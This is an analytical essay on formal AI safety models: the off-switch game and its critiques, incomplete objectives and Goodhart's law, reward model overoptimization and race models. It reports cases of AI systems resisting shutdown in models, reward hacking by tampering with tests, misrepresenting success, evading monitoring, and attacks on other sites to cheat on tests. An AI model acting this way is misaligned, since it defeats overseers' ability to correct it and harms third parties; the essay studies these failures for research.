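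In a second case from *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025), Rob is more confident and thinks the value lies between −10 and 90. Booking is now worth 40, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Rob should still ask, but the advantage has shrunk from 8 to 0.5.

### Why free information helps

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their reasoning "exactly analogous" to a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967. Good proved that people who maximize expected utility never expect to do worse by getting free information before they decide.

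Choosing the best option for each possible report does at least as well, on average, as choosing one option for all of them. The car buyer from the first section is an example. At a price of $7,000, a car with a 20 percent chance of a fault offers her an expected gain of $1,400. Suppose an honest mechanic inspects it for free, with the error rates given there. She turns down the 26 cars in 100 that the mechanic reports as faulty and buys the other 74, which are worth about $9,780 on average. Her expected gain rises to $2,060. If the mechanic's reports were too weak to change her decision, she would ignore them and still expect $1,400.

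In the off-switch game, the robot learns from the human's decision whether U, the value of its proposed action to the human, is positive. If the switch went off at random, the robot would learn nothing about U, and waiting would never be strictly better than both acting immediately and switching itself off. So uncertainty alone does not make the robot defer. It must also believe that the human knows something it doesn't and will act on that knowledge.

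### Toddlers and other imperfect humans

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues devote much of their paper to humans who make mistakes. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do, and the toddler could not recognise a driving problem or respond sensibly to one. They write that showing the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible.

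They model an imperfect human as "noisily rational", which means that she makes more mistakes when little is at stake. She allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means more noise. They also assume that the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, show that under these assumptions the robot defers exactly when

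|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

The robot therefore defers if it is uncertain enough, and stops deferring if it is too confident or the human is too noisy.

Under this formula, a robot that leans towards acting will defer as long as the human's decisions are wrong no more often than its own decision to act would be. If Rob's belief about the hotel were a bell curve with the same mean and variance as his second belief, the booking would be a mistake about 8 percent of the time, so Rob would defer to a noisily rational Alice if she erred in up to about 8 percent of cases.

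The pattern of Alice's mistakes matters as much as their frequency. If she is instead equally likely to err whatever the stakes, Rob should stop deferring at an error rate of only 2.6 percent, because she will now sometimes veto very good bookings by mistake.

Neth uses errors of this second kind, with the original evenly spread belief from −10 to 90. Let ε be the probability that Rob receives the wrong answer, whether because a noisy connection turns "no" into "yes" or because Alice says something she doesn't mean. Asking is then worth

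0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 + 0.1 × ε × (−5) = 40.5 − 41ε

Booking without asking is worth 40, so Rob should stop asking once ε exceeds about 1.2 percent. The same calculation gives a very different limit for Russell's original example.

| Rob's belief about the booking's value | Booking outright | Asking, no errors | Asking, error rate ε | Error rate above which Rob should not ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
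| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 18 − 26ε | about 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 40.5 − 41ε | about 1.2% |

The result is therefore robust only when the robot has substantial doubts. Neth points out that no positive error rate is small enough to guarantee deference, because one can always make the robot more confident.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) had already dropped the assumptions of a bell curve and a particular noise formula. It showed that, for any belief and any pattern of human error, five numbers determine the robot's choice: the chance that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the chance that the human decides correctly in each case. Its proof yields the formula above, though the printed theorem has an error in one subscript. A designer can use the formula to check a particular application, but somebody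 has to supply the five numbers, and the robot will use its own estimates of them.

### Listening is not the same as obeying

A robot may seem right to distrust an unreliable human. If Alice gives the wrong answer 2 percent of the time and Rob's belief about the hotel is accurate, she does slightly better on average if Rob doesn't ask. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a supporting result by Smitha Milli and others, who showed that when people are imperfectly rational, a robot that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that follows every order.

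Neth accepts that Rob's behaviour is rational given its beliefs, but points out that those beliefs may be badly wrong, which matters much more once Rob no longer assumes that Alice never errs. Suppose Alice would hate the hotel, which has a value of −100 to her, while Rob is sure the value lies between −10 and 90. If Rob believes that Alice never errs, it asks, she refuses, and its mistake does no harm, but if it thinks she gives the wrong answer 2 percent of the time, it books the room without asking.

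The off-switch game was meant to help designers who cannot write down human preferences correctly. Neth's strongest argument is that once the human can err, safety depends on giving the robot a sensible starting belief about those preferences, and he sees no reason to think this is easier than writing them down correctly. To show how serious a mistake could be, he uses another of Russell's examples, a plan to stop climate change that would turn the sky permanently orange. A robot that is confident in the plan and slightly distrustful of people's answers would go ahead without asking.

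The hotel case does not contradict Good's theorem, because learning Alice's answer leaves the robot free to choose what to do, while deferring commits it to following her answer. At an error rate of 2 percent, listening is worth 40 to Rob, the same as booking outright, because he would book the room whatever she said. Obeying is worth 39.68. The car buyer is in the same position. If she knows that the mechanic raises the alarm for every car, she loses nothing by hearing his free advice, but promising to follow it would cost her the $1,400.

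Neth also questions whether an AI would always value learning. Good's theorem assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility, but some theories of rational choice give extra weight to the worst outcomes or allow beliefs too vague for exact probabilities. Agents that follow these theories sometimes turn down free information because evidence can mislead. Designers might want such an agent, since many people are cautious in this way.

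The theorem also assumes that the agent is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, and any physical machine can malfunction, so a sophisticated AI would probably assign some probability to updating wrongly. Neth has shown elsewhere that such an agent can sometimes rationally reject free information.

These two arguments establish less than the one about misleading answers. They show that a machine could refuse shutdown in some situations, but not how common those situations are. Neth replies that a single refusal could be catastrophic and that nobody has given a good reason to think refusals would be extremely rare. That is enough to reject a guarantee that uncertain machines will accept shutdown, but not to show that they would usually resist.

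### Errors in the robot's own code

The robot in the theorem may be unsure about U, but it has to regard a harmful outcome as possible. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows what a programming error can do to this condition. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the broader framework behind the game, in which a robot learns a person's goals from her behaviour.)

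In Carey's example, an action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to the human. One robot in ten has a sign error in its code and calculates 2 or 54 instead. Both numbers are positive, so the faulty robot rates the action as good whatever the human says, and it ignores an order to shut down. The error and the harmful case coincide 5 percent of the time, which produces an average loss of 2.5 across all cases. The human can gain at most 2 the rest of the time, so she would be better off without the robot.

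In the simplest version, wiring the robot to obey the button regardless of its beliefs solves the problem and gives the human an expected gain of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can reach its goal by avoiding the button, it does so. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on something like one small, verified component, not on the correctness of everything the robot believes about human values. This is sensible, since people need an off switch most when something else has gone wrong.

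A robot can also lose its uncertainty by learning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, and others call this the problem of fully updated deference. Once a robot has learned all it can about its owner's preferences, it learns nothing new from her objections. This is harmless if the robot has learned her preferences correctly. But in an example by Adam Gleave, a robot has wrongly concluded that its owner loves vanilla ice cream. When she asks for chocolate, it may decide that she is biased against admitting she prefers vanilla.

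### More rounds, more knowledge, more machines

The original game lasts one round, and the robot loses nothing by asking. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, changed each condition. ("Corrigibility" means a machine's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off.) They imagine a game of 100 rounds in which one action is worth −1 and another is worth 1. The robot proposes the bad action and the human tells it to shut down. The robot correctly infers that the action was bad, but it stays on because it may find a better one in the remaining 99 rounds. If the human can also answer "wait", the robot again accepts shutdown, because she can then say "off" only when she wants it to shut down.

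Asking also takes people's time. A household robot that requested permission before picking up each mug would be nearly useless, so a robot that weighs the human's effort against the benefit of asking will sometimes act without asking. Breaking plans into small steps that people can judge easily can reduce human error, but it also increases the number of questions.

Another assumption is that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped it, and Russell is one of the authors. In their example, an AI has code for deleting some files. The human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code is of the older or the newer type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

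| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | 3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks, the human does best by refusing on version 1.0 and approving on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. They do better if the AI runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code. The human can then infer from being asked that the code is newer, and the average payoff rises to 1.75. The human in this example is perfectly rational and shares the AI's goal, but under the best policy the AI still acts without asking her half the time.

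Garber and colleagues prove that an AI can always defer to a human who knows everything it knows without doing worse. But giving people more information can also make AI systems defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI defers less often to a human who sees the full version number than to one who sees only the first digit. In another example, letting the AI send one extra message takes it from always deferring to almost never deferring. The AI could safely defer every time if it had enough messages to convey everything it has observed, but a smaller increase can make it defer less.

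These results show only that such cases are possible, and Garber and colleagues ask whether they are common in the real world. The added information never lowers the best achievable payoff for a rational human, so less deference is not necessarily a loss. It is a loss if the payoff leaves out something the human cares about, which is the usual reason for wanting an off switch.

Agrawal and colleagues similarly found that a result for one machine may not hold for several. Machines that would each defer alone also defer together if the effects of their actions simply add up, but they may not if the effects combine in other ways.

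### "Provably beneficial"

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stated many of the model's limits themselves. In their conclusion, they describe the game as a "one-shot decision problem" and leave repeated play and misspecified models to future work. They also warn that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, consult that source, and only then decide whether to act.

Near the start, "The Off-Switch Game" compares its model to the Prisoner's Dilemma and says that it stands in for situations with many people, many machines, deception and physical coercion. It expresses the belief that the model's "core insights" generalize, by which it means that agents should be uncertain about the quality of their actions. This still holds up as advice to designers after most of the later work, but the theorem's claim that deferring to the human is "never worse" does not.

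Russell's talks made stronger claims over time. A slide in Russell (2017) reads "Theorem: it's in the robot's interest to allow it", just below the premise that the human will switch the robot off only if that leads to better outcomes. In another set of slides from the same month, Russell (2017) lists "The human is provably better off with the robot" as a "desired theorem" and proposes to move the framework "gradually towards reality". Two years later, Russell (2019) presents the benefit as a result, showing the game with the line "Theorem: robot is provably beneficial".

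Russell used the same line in another, undated set of slides. There it follows a robot's thought that the human might switch it off, "But only if I'm doing something wrong", which assumes that the human is perfectly rational. The line is true inside the game, where a robot that defers to such a human leaves her at least as well off as if it were switched off. An audience could easily take it as a claim about real robots, though slides are brief and Russell may have explained the conditions aloud.

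*Human Compatible* is more careful. Russell writes that a theorem about the real world needs axioms that are true of the real world, and that otherwise the theorem is about an imaginary world. He says researchers are a long way from proving such a theorem for truly intelligent machines. Neth doubts that they can easily prove one, because the assumptions needed to prove deference may not hold for real AI systems, and weakening them until they do hold may leave very little that can be proved. He allows that someone might find assumptions in between.

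### A principle for designers

The model can fairly be defended as a proposal for how to build machines rather than a prediction of how existing ones behave. Engineers usually give a machine a fixed objective. The proposal is to leave the machine uncertain about its objective and have it treat human intervention as evidence about what that objective is. The game is also a counterexample to the claim that any machine capable of pursuing goals must resist being switched off, since its robot pursues a goal optimally and still does not disable its off switch.

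Gleave defends the work by saying that, to the best of his knowledge, Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors never believed they had solved the problem for robots with faulty models. Freedman and Gleave add that the robots in their own variants usually fail cautiously, by pausing or gathering more information, and are unlikely to carry out the plan that the human has just rejected. This is encouraging, but it does not cover Carey's faulty robot, which carries out the rejected plan.

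Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also measure a drawback of this principle. A robot that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants defers more but is less useful, and the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from. They therefore advise designers to represent uncertainty accurately rather than add as much as possible. That advice is difficult to follow, and Carey's example shows what happens when the representation is wrong.

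### Why the result does not carry over to language models

The robot in the game holds an explicit probability distribution over what the human wants, calculates the value of each choice and picks the best. Language models are not built this way. Training adjusts a network until its output scores well, which does not require it to contain a distribution over human utilities or to calculate the value of a person's veto. Neth notes that nothing in the transformer, the design behind most current language models, obviously corresponds to maximizing expected utility. A chatbot's statement that it is unsure what a user wants does not show that the kind of uncertainty the theorem requires controls its actions.

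Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, come closer to machine learning practice. In their version, the human first sends the robot examples of her preferences, such as which of two risotto recipes she likes better, and the robot estimates her tastes from them. They prove that if she sometimes errs, the robot will defer only if it is uncertain about her tastes, though uncertainty alone may not be enough. If communication reduces utility, a robot that is certain of her tastes never defers, even if she is perfectly rational.

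They also ran 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy preferences in each. Robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes deferred, but a robot that kept only its best estimate, which they liken to using an ordinary neural network, never did. They conclude that designers should avoid models that do not represent uncertainty.

Language models can defer even though the simulated robot does not. The robot still calculates expected utilities, and it does not ask because it estimates that asking has no value. Developers can train a language model to request permission or stop when told to, whether or not it calculates expected utilities. In the shutdown tests described earlier, some models complied and others did not, and the off-switch game explains neither result.

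Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes building deference in directly. The design replaces a single learned reward with five separate objectives in strict order of priority: deference, keeping the switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact and, last, the task itself. Nayebi proves guarantees that hold over many steps, even when the system learns each objective with some error. The guarantees depend on keeping the objectives separate, so they do not cover a language model whose training combines helpfulness, honesty and obedience into one score.

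## The incomplete-objective model and the claim that any omitted value is lost

The robot in the off-switch game is unsure what its owner wants, but designers more often give a machine a fixed objective that leaves out some of what they care about, because they forget it or cannot measure it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that under certain conditions a machine that pursues any such objective for long enough will leave the person it works for arbitrarily badly off. The conditions matter because, with the same budget and the same omission, one reasonable description of what a person values leads to disaster and another leaves the person better off than before.

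### The model and its two theorems

A person cares about several attributes of the world and always wants more of each, but the machine's objective depends on only some of them. A constraint limits which combinations of attributes are possible. Once the machine has used up any slack, it can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a floor, the lowest level it can reach. The machine may make its changes in any order, as long as its objective eventually gets as high as the constraint allows.

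The first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective, so the state would not be final. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this unsurprising and note that the final state "may not even be suboptimal".

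The second theorem gives two conditions under which optimizing an incomplete objective causes harm. The first is that, for every utility level u, the possible states worth at least u form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. This typically holds when each attribute yields less benefit per unit of resources as it grows. The second condition is that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. When both conditions hold, the person's utility ends at or below u, whichever incomplete objective the machine has. If the compactness condition fails, a machine could fully pursue at least one incomplete objective without permanently pushing utility below some level.

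How bad "arbitrarily badly off" can be therefore depends on the floors. Every attribute in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has a floor, and utility cannot fall below its value when all the attributes are at their floors, so the loss in any one world is finite. They write that the robot's states will be "unboundedly undesirable in the limit", but the loss grows without limit only across a series of worlds with lower and lower floors.

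The loss is modest in the main example in "Consequences of Misaligned AI", a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but include only the first two in the machine's objective. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. If the machine maximizes the sum of revenue and engagement, each ends at about 7.1, and diversity and well-being end at zero. Total utility is then about 14.1, compared with a possible 20. Pushing well-being below zero would not help maximize that sum, because a negative level counts as much toward the limit of 100 as a positive level of the same size. The example therefore violates the theorem's assumption that lowering an attribute always frees resources.

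### One budget, two results

A smaller example shows what the outcome depends on. Suppose two goods, x and y, share a budget of 10, so x + y can be at most 10. The world starts at (2, 2), and the machine is instructed only to increase x. Suppose it uses the remaining 6 first and then takes resources from y. The person's utility is either ln x + ln y or √x + √y.

| State (x, y) | Sum of logarithms | Sum of square roots |
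|---|---|---|
| (2, 2), the start | 1.39 | 2.83 |
| (8, 2), slack used up | 2.77 | 4.24 |
| (9, 1) | 2.20 | 4.00 |
| (9.9, 0.1) | −0.01 | 3.46 |
| (10, 0), the end | minus infinity | 3.16 |
| (5, 5), the best possible | 3.22 | 4.47 |

The machine does the same thing in both columns, and y disappears completely. With logarithms, no amount of x can make up for having no y. With square roots, the person ends well short of the best possible state but better off than at the start. The catastrophe depends on how bad it is to have none of one good, and diminishing returns alone do not produce it, since both versions have them.

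The result also depends on the starting point and on how low y can fall. From (3, 3), where the square roots add up to 3.46, the machine would leave the person slightly worse off. If y could not fall below 0.5, the logarithmic utility would end at 1.56, higher than at the start.

The value of minus infinity results partly from the scale used to measure utility. The product xy ranks every pair of positive amounts exactly as the sum of logarithms does, but it falls from 4 at the start to zero at the end. The person ends up worse off on either scale. The infinite loss matters when there is risk, because someone who maximizes the expected sum of logarithms would refuse any gamble with even a tiny chance of losing all of y.

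Like the theorem, the example assumes that the goods compete. A machine that needs electricity to meet its target has a reason to keep the power grid running, even if its objective omits the grid.

### Two remedies

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse one remedy in which the machine holds every omitted attribute at its starting level. Any gain in the objective is then a gain for the person, provided the objective values the listed attributes as the person does. In the two-good example, the machine would stop at (8, 2), which is better than the start in both versions. This remedy is difficult to apply because the machine has to avoid affecting a long list of things that nobody has written down.

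The other remedy is for the person to revise the objective at regular intervals. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because the machine could destroy a lot of y for a tiny gain in x before the first revision. The only safe choice is then to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the machine never wastes resources. Under this assumption, the person can list the attributes that currently bring the most benefit per unit of resources, let the machine improve them for a while, and then change the list. In the example, the person would switch the objective from x to y at (8, 2) and stop the machine at (5, 5).

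This works if the machine changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up and does not resist changes to its objective. The off-switch game addresses the problem of resistance. Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state in the model, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that each would be hard to implement.

### King Midas and extreme values

Russell (2014) made the argument informally in *Of myths and moonshine*, before the theorem existed. He wrote that a system whose objective covers only some variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and that if people care about one of those variables, the solution "may be highly undesirable". He compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

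Russell's "often" and "may" are accurate. In the first theorem's case, "often" becomes "always" because every omitted attribute takes up resources that the machine could use for its objective. But a machine has no such reason to change a variable that affects neither its objective nor its resources. "May" is needed because the two columns of the table differ.

The Midas story, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also use, doesn't show that difference. Midas starves because nobody can live without food, so his case resembles the logarithmic version. If his touch had worked only on his garden, he would have lost his roses but become very rich.

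Russell (2022) argues in *If We Succeed* that giving machines fixed objectives will become "progressively untenable" because objectives are so difficult to specify completely and correctly. This difficulty is a reason to expect omissions, but it does not imply that every omission is ruinous.

Other statements come closer to a universal claim. "Consequences of Misaligned AI" says in a caption that giving a robot one fixed, incomplete objective "reliably leads to the human actor losing utility, compared to the initial state". The square-root example contradicts this unless the theorem's conditions are added. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) begins by saying that AIs learn to reward hack (get a high score in a way the designer did not intend) because training measures "incompletely track the complexity of human aims".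 The evidence Rogero then describes is more varied than this suggests.

### Goodhart's law in small worlds

Goodhart's law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Exam results are a fair guide to what students know until the pressure to do well makes cheating worthwhile. In AI research, the law has come to mean that optimizing an imperfect measure (a proxy) improves the true objective up to a point and then makes it worse.

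Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tested how often optimizing a proxy first raises the true reward and then lowers it. They used small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching trees. They chose a random reward function as the true one and created proxies by blending it with another random reward function in varying proportions. Then they optimized each proxy with increasing pressure and recorded the true reward. The effect appeared in 19.3 percent of their experiments, and they call it "common (albeit not universal)".

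They explain the effect geometrically. Each policy corresponds to a point that records how often the agent takes each action in each state. The possible points form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction. Training moves the policy in the proxy's direction. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's, the true reward rises at first. When the policy reaches a face, it can only move along that face, and the new direction may lead away from the true objective. A smaller angle between the two rewards makes this less likely.

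This is good evidence against the claim that optimizing an imperfect objective always backfires. But the 19.3 percent figure comes from a particular mixture of random worlds and random proxies, so it doesn't estimate how often real systems fail. The experiment also could not have found an unlimited loss, because Karwowski and colleagues scaled the true reward so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1.

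They also derived a rule for stopping early, which requires an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. The rule prevented the fall in every experiment, but lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Designers who used it would therefore give up substantial reward in cases where the proxy would have done no harm.

An objective can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that has to pass through an intermediate state to reach its real goal. If the proxy objective gives even a small reward for being in that state, the agent may collect the most proxy reward by staying there forever.

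### Optimizing a learned reward

Developers of chatbots usually cannot write down what makes an answer good, so they train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. They then train the chatbot to score well on it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens when this training goes too far. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of people and called its scores the "gold" reward. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments, then optimized answers to score well on the smaller models.

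The gold reward rose and then fell. One of their methods was to generate n answers and keep the one that the small model scored highest. The gold reward then followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the choice of answers has moved from the original chatbot's, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The reward peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at d = α/β. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the decline. Taken literally, the formula falls without limit as d grows, but Gao and colleagues tested it only up to n = 60,000.

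An imperfect proxy alone does not explain the decline. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Each extra point on the proxy then brings half a point of true reward on average, so the gains are smaller than the proxy's but never reverse. Gao and colleagues concluded that there must be another cause, such as errors that are not normally distributed.

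Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied how the errors are distributed. Developers often penalize a chatbot for moving too far from its original behaviour, as measured by KL divergence. This is a crude version of the first remedy above, since it discourages change in everything, including what nobody listed. Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty can fail if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are not very rare. For example, suppose a reward model mistakenly gives some worthless answers a score of a million. A chatbot that gives such an answer once in 100,000 replies raises its average score by 10 without changing its other replies. The penalty is tiny if the original chatbot already gave such answers often enough.

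"Catastrophic" here means that the chatbot has a very high score but is no more useful than before training. That would waste the training but is far milder than the unlimited loss the word suggests. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of an answer's true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes true quality rise without limit.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails. The remaining worry is that the errors may depend on how good the answer is. If they are larger for mediocre answers than for excellent ones, heavy optimization can select mediocre answers even when the errors are light-tailed and average zero. Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence probably explains the decline that Gao and colleagues saw.

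Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a much larger gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever was smaller. When the number of comparisons is the limit, doubling the gain requires raising that number to the fourth power, for example from 100 to 100 million. This result limits how much good a proxy can do, but it does not determine how much harm results from optimizing past that point.

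### Catastrophe with bounded losses

A finite loss can be catastrophic. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) derive a catastrophe even though they restrict all rewards to between −1 and 1. They assume that nearly all possible outcomes are worth close to nothing, while the world as it is has substantial value. A robot that acts at random would mostly fall over and leave the world as it is. A superintelligent robot that maximizes an arbitrary function of its camera images would rearrange the world to suit that function, and almost any such arrangement would be worthless to people.

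Marklund and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective about outcomes causes a catastrophe unless the objective contains an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and produces good outcomes.

This is a better argument for concern than the minus infinity in the logarithmic example, because it does not depend on an unlimited scale. Marklund and colleagues say it applies to any objective that current industrial methods produce. But the theorem also assumes an agent that knows its environment and finds the best possible policy for its objective. Present systems are far from that, and developers train them partly to imitate people, which Marklund and colleagues treat as a different kind of objective. They also note that most reward hacking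 in earlier research was benign.

### Reward hacking since 2025

Newer studies leave little doubt that widely used AI systems exploit gaps in their objectives. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited bugs in scoring code to get impossibly high scores, although they showed that they knew users did not want this. According to Rogero, the software company Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a standard programming test. The auditor judged that in 63 percent of the successful attempts, the model had looked up a known solution instead of working one out. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) attributes this kind of behaviour to a reward that "only partly specifies the objective", which is also the starting point of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

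Cheating rates vary too much to support a claim about all AI systems. In Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had extra reinforcement learning, cheated substantially more often than the closely related DeepSeek-V3 on identical tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found that most models cheated more as tasks got harder, and that telling them to follow the rules reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. Rogero reports that studies disagree about whether more capable models cheat more often. These mixed findings fit poorly with the simple prediction that better optimization of a flawed objective produces worse results, although more capable models do cheat in more sophisticated ways.

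Most of these cases also involve a different failure from the one in the theorem. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's machine does increase the attributes in its objective, at the expense of others. A model that tampers with a test raises its score without producing working code, so it fails to deliver even the good that the designers tried to measure. The closest match to the theorem is an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models attacked the website Hugging Face and several other victims, apparently, according to Rogero, to cheat on tests they had been set. It fits the theorem because the models sacrificed other people's security, which was not part of the score.

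That incident was serious, but many omissions turn out to be minor. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how a reward meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality also favoured metaphors about creatures. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175 percent more often, and the habit spread to conversations where the personality was switched off. No objective covered how often ChatGPT should mention goblins, yet the frequency did not go to an extreme. OpenAI found the cause and corrected the objective by removing the reward, much as the second remedy recommends.

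Between these extremes, Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2 percent of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2 percent. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Anthropic researchers tried to find out how bad the effects of reward hacking can get by training a large model on 80 tasks they knew it could cheat on. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorized cyberattacks and tampered with its reward, but the researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or sought reward beyond the task at hand.

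These studies strongly support the claim that AI systems exploit incomplete objectives, sometimes harming others, but they do not test the further claim that the resulting loss is unbounded. They report cheating rates, scores and particular incidents, and none follows a system as it optimizes a fixed objective to the limit without human intervention. Cheating rates also don't measure how far each omitted good could fall or how much people would mind, and estimating the worst possible loss requires knowing both.

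## Race models and the claim that competition forces developers to cut safety

A developer who knows that a system's objective is incomplete, or that its off switch might fail, can hold the system back until the problem is fixed. Many people think competition makes this impossible, because a rival that skips the precautions will finish first. In some formal models of such races, competition leads to dangerous shortcuts, but in other models, or in the same models with different parameter values, self-interested rivals choose to be careful.

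### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

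A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, skill matters much more than risk-taking, because dropping every precaution adds at most 1 to a team's score.

The equilibrium level of safety depends on what the teams know. (Where a formula gives more than 1, the team chooses total safety.)

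- If no team knows any capability, even its own, every team chooses s = μ/(en).
- If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1).
- If every team knows all the capabilities, the winner chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second-best team.

The first formula balances the gain from cutting safety against the loss. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so its expected payoff rises by seε/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and lower safety makes that win riskier, which reduces its expected payoff by ε/n. The two effects cancel when s = μ/(en).

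Putting numbers into the formulas gives these chances of disaster when μ = 2:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

More teams and more enmity both raise the risk in this model. More surprisingly, knowing a rival's capability can raise it too. Suppose two teams each regard losing as no better than disaster, and both know that their capabilities are 1.5 and 1.3. The weaker team drops every precaution. To stay ahead, the stronger team must then limit its safety level to its lead, 0.2, which makes the chance of disaster 80 percent. If it had known only its own capability, it would have chosen a safety level of 0.75. Knowing the rival's capability would have made the race safer if the rival had been far behind,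 but on average it raises the risk in this example.

Armstrong and colleagues say in their abstract that the danger increases when teams know more about one another's capabilities. Their formulas contain exceptions, which they discuss later in the paper. With two teams and both μ and e at 0.5, the risk is 78 percent when each team knows only its own capability and 67 percent when both know everything. Adding teams can also lower the risk. If μ is 5, e is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

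The claim that competition forces developers to cut safety is therefore false even inside this model. In the top left cell of the table, two teams that hate each other both choose total safety, because skill matters so much that cutting corners isn't worth the risk. But risk never rises in the model when μ goes up or enmity goes down. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the finding about enmity, using the same model to study firms that promise to share extreme profits.

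### Two laboratories

In this model, teams choose once and cannot make agreements. A smaller game makes it easier to see when an agreement would hold. Two laboratories compete for a prize worth 10, and a disaster destroys the prize and makes each laboratory lose 10. If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 5. If only one cuts corners, it always finishes first but causes a disaster with probability p. If both cut corners, each finishes first half the time, and the probability of disaster is still p.

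| This laboratory | Its rival | Expected payoff | At p = 0.1 | At p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Cuts corners | Careful | 10 − 20p | 8 | 2 |
| Careful | Cuts corners | −10p | −1 | −4 |
| Cuts corners | Cuts corners | 5 − 15p | 3.5 | −1 |

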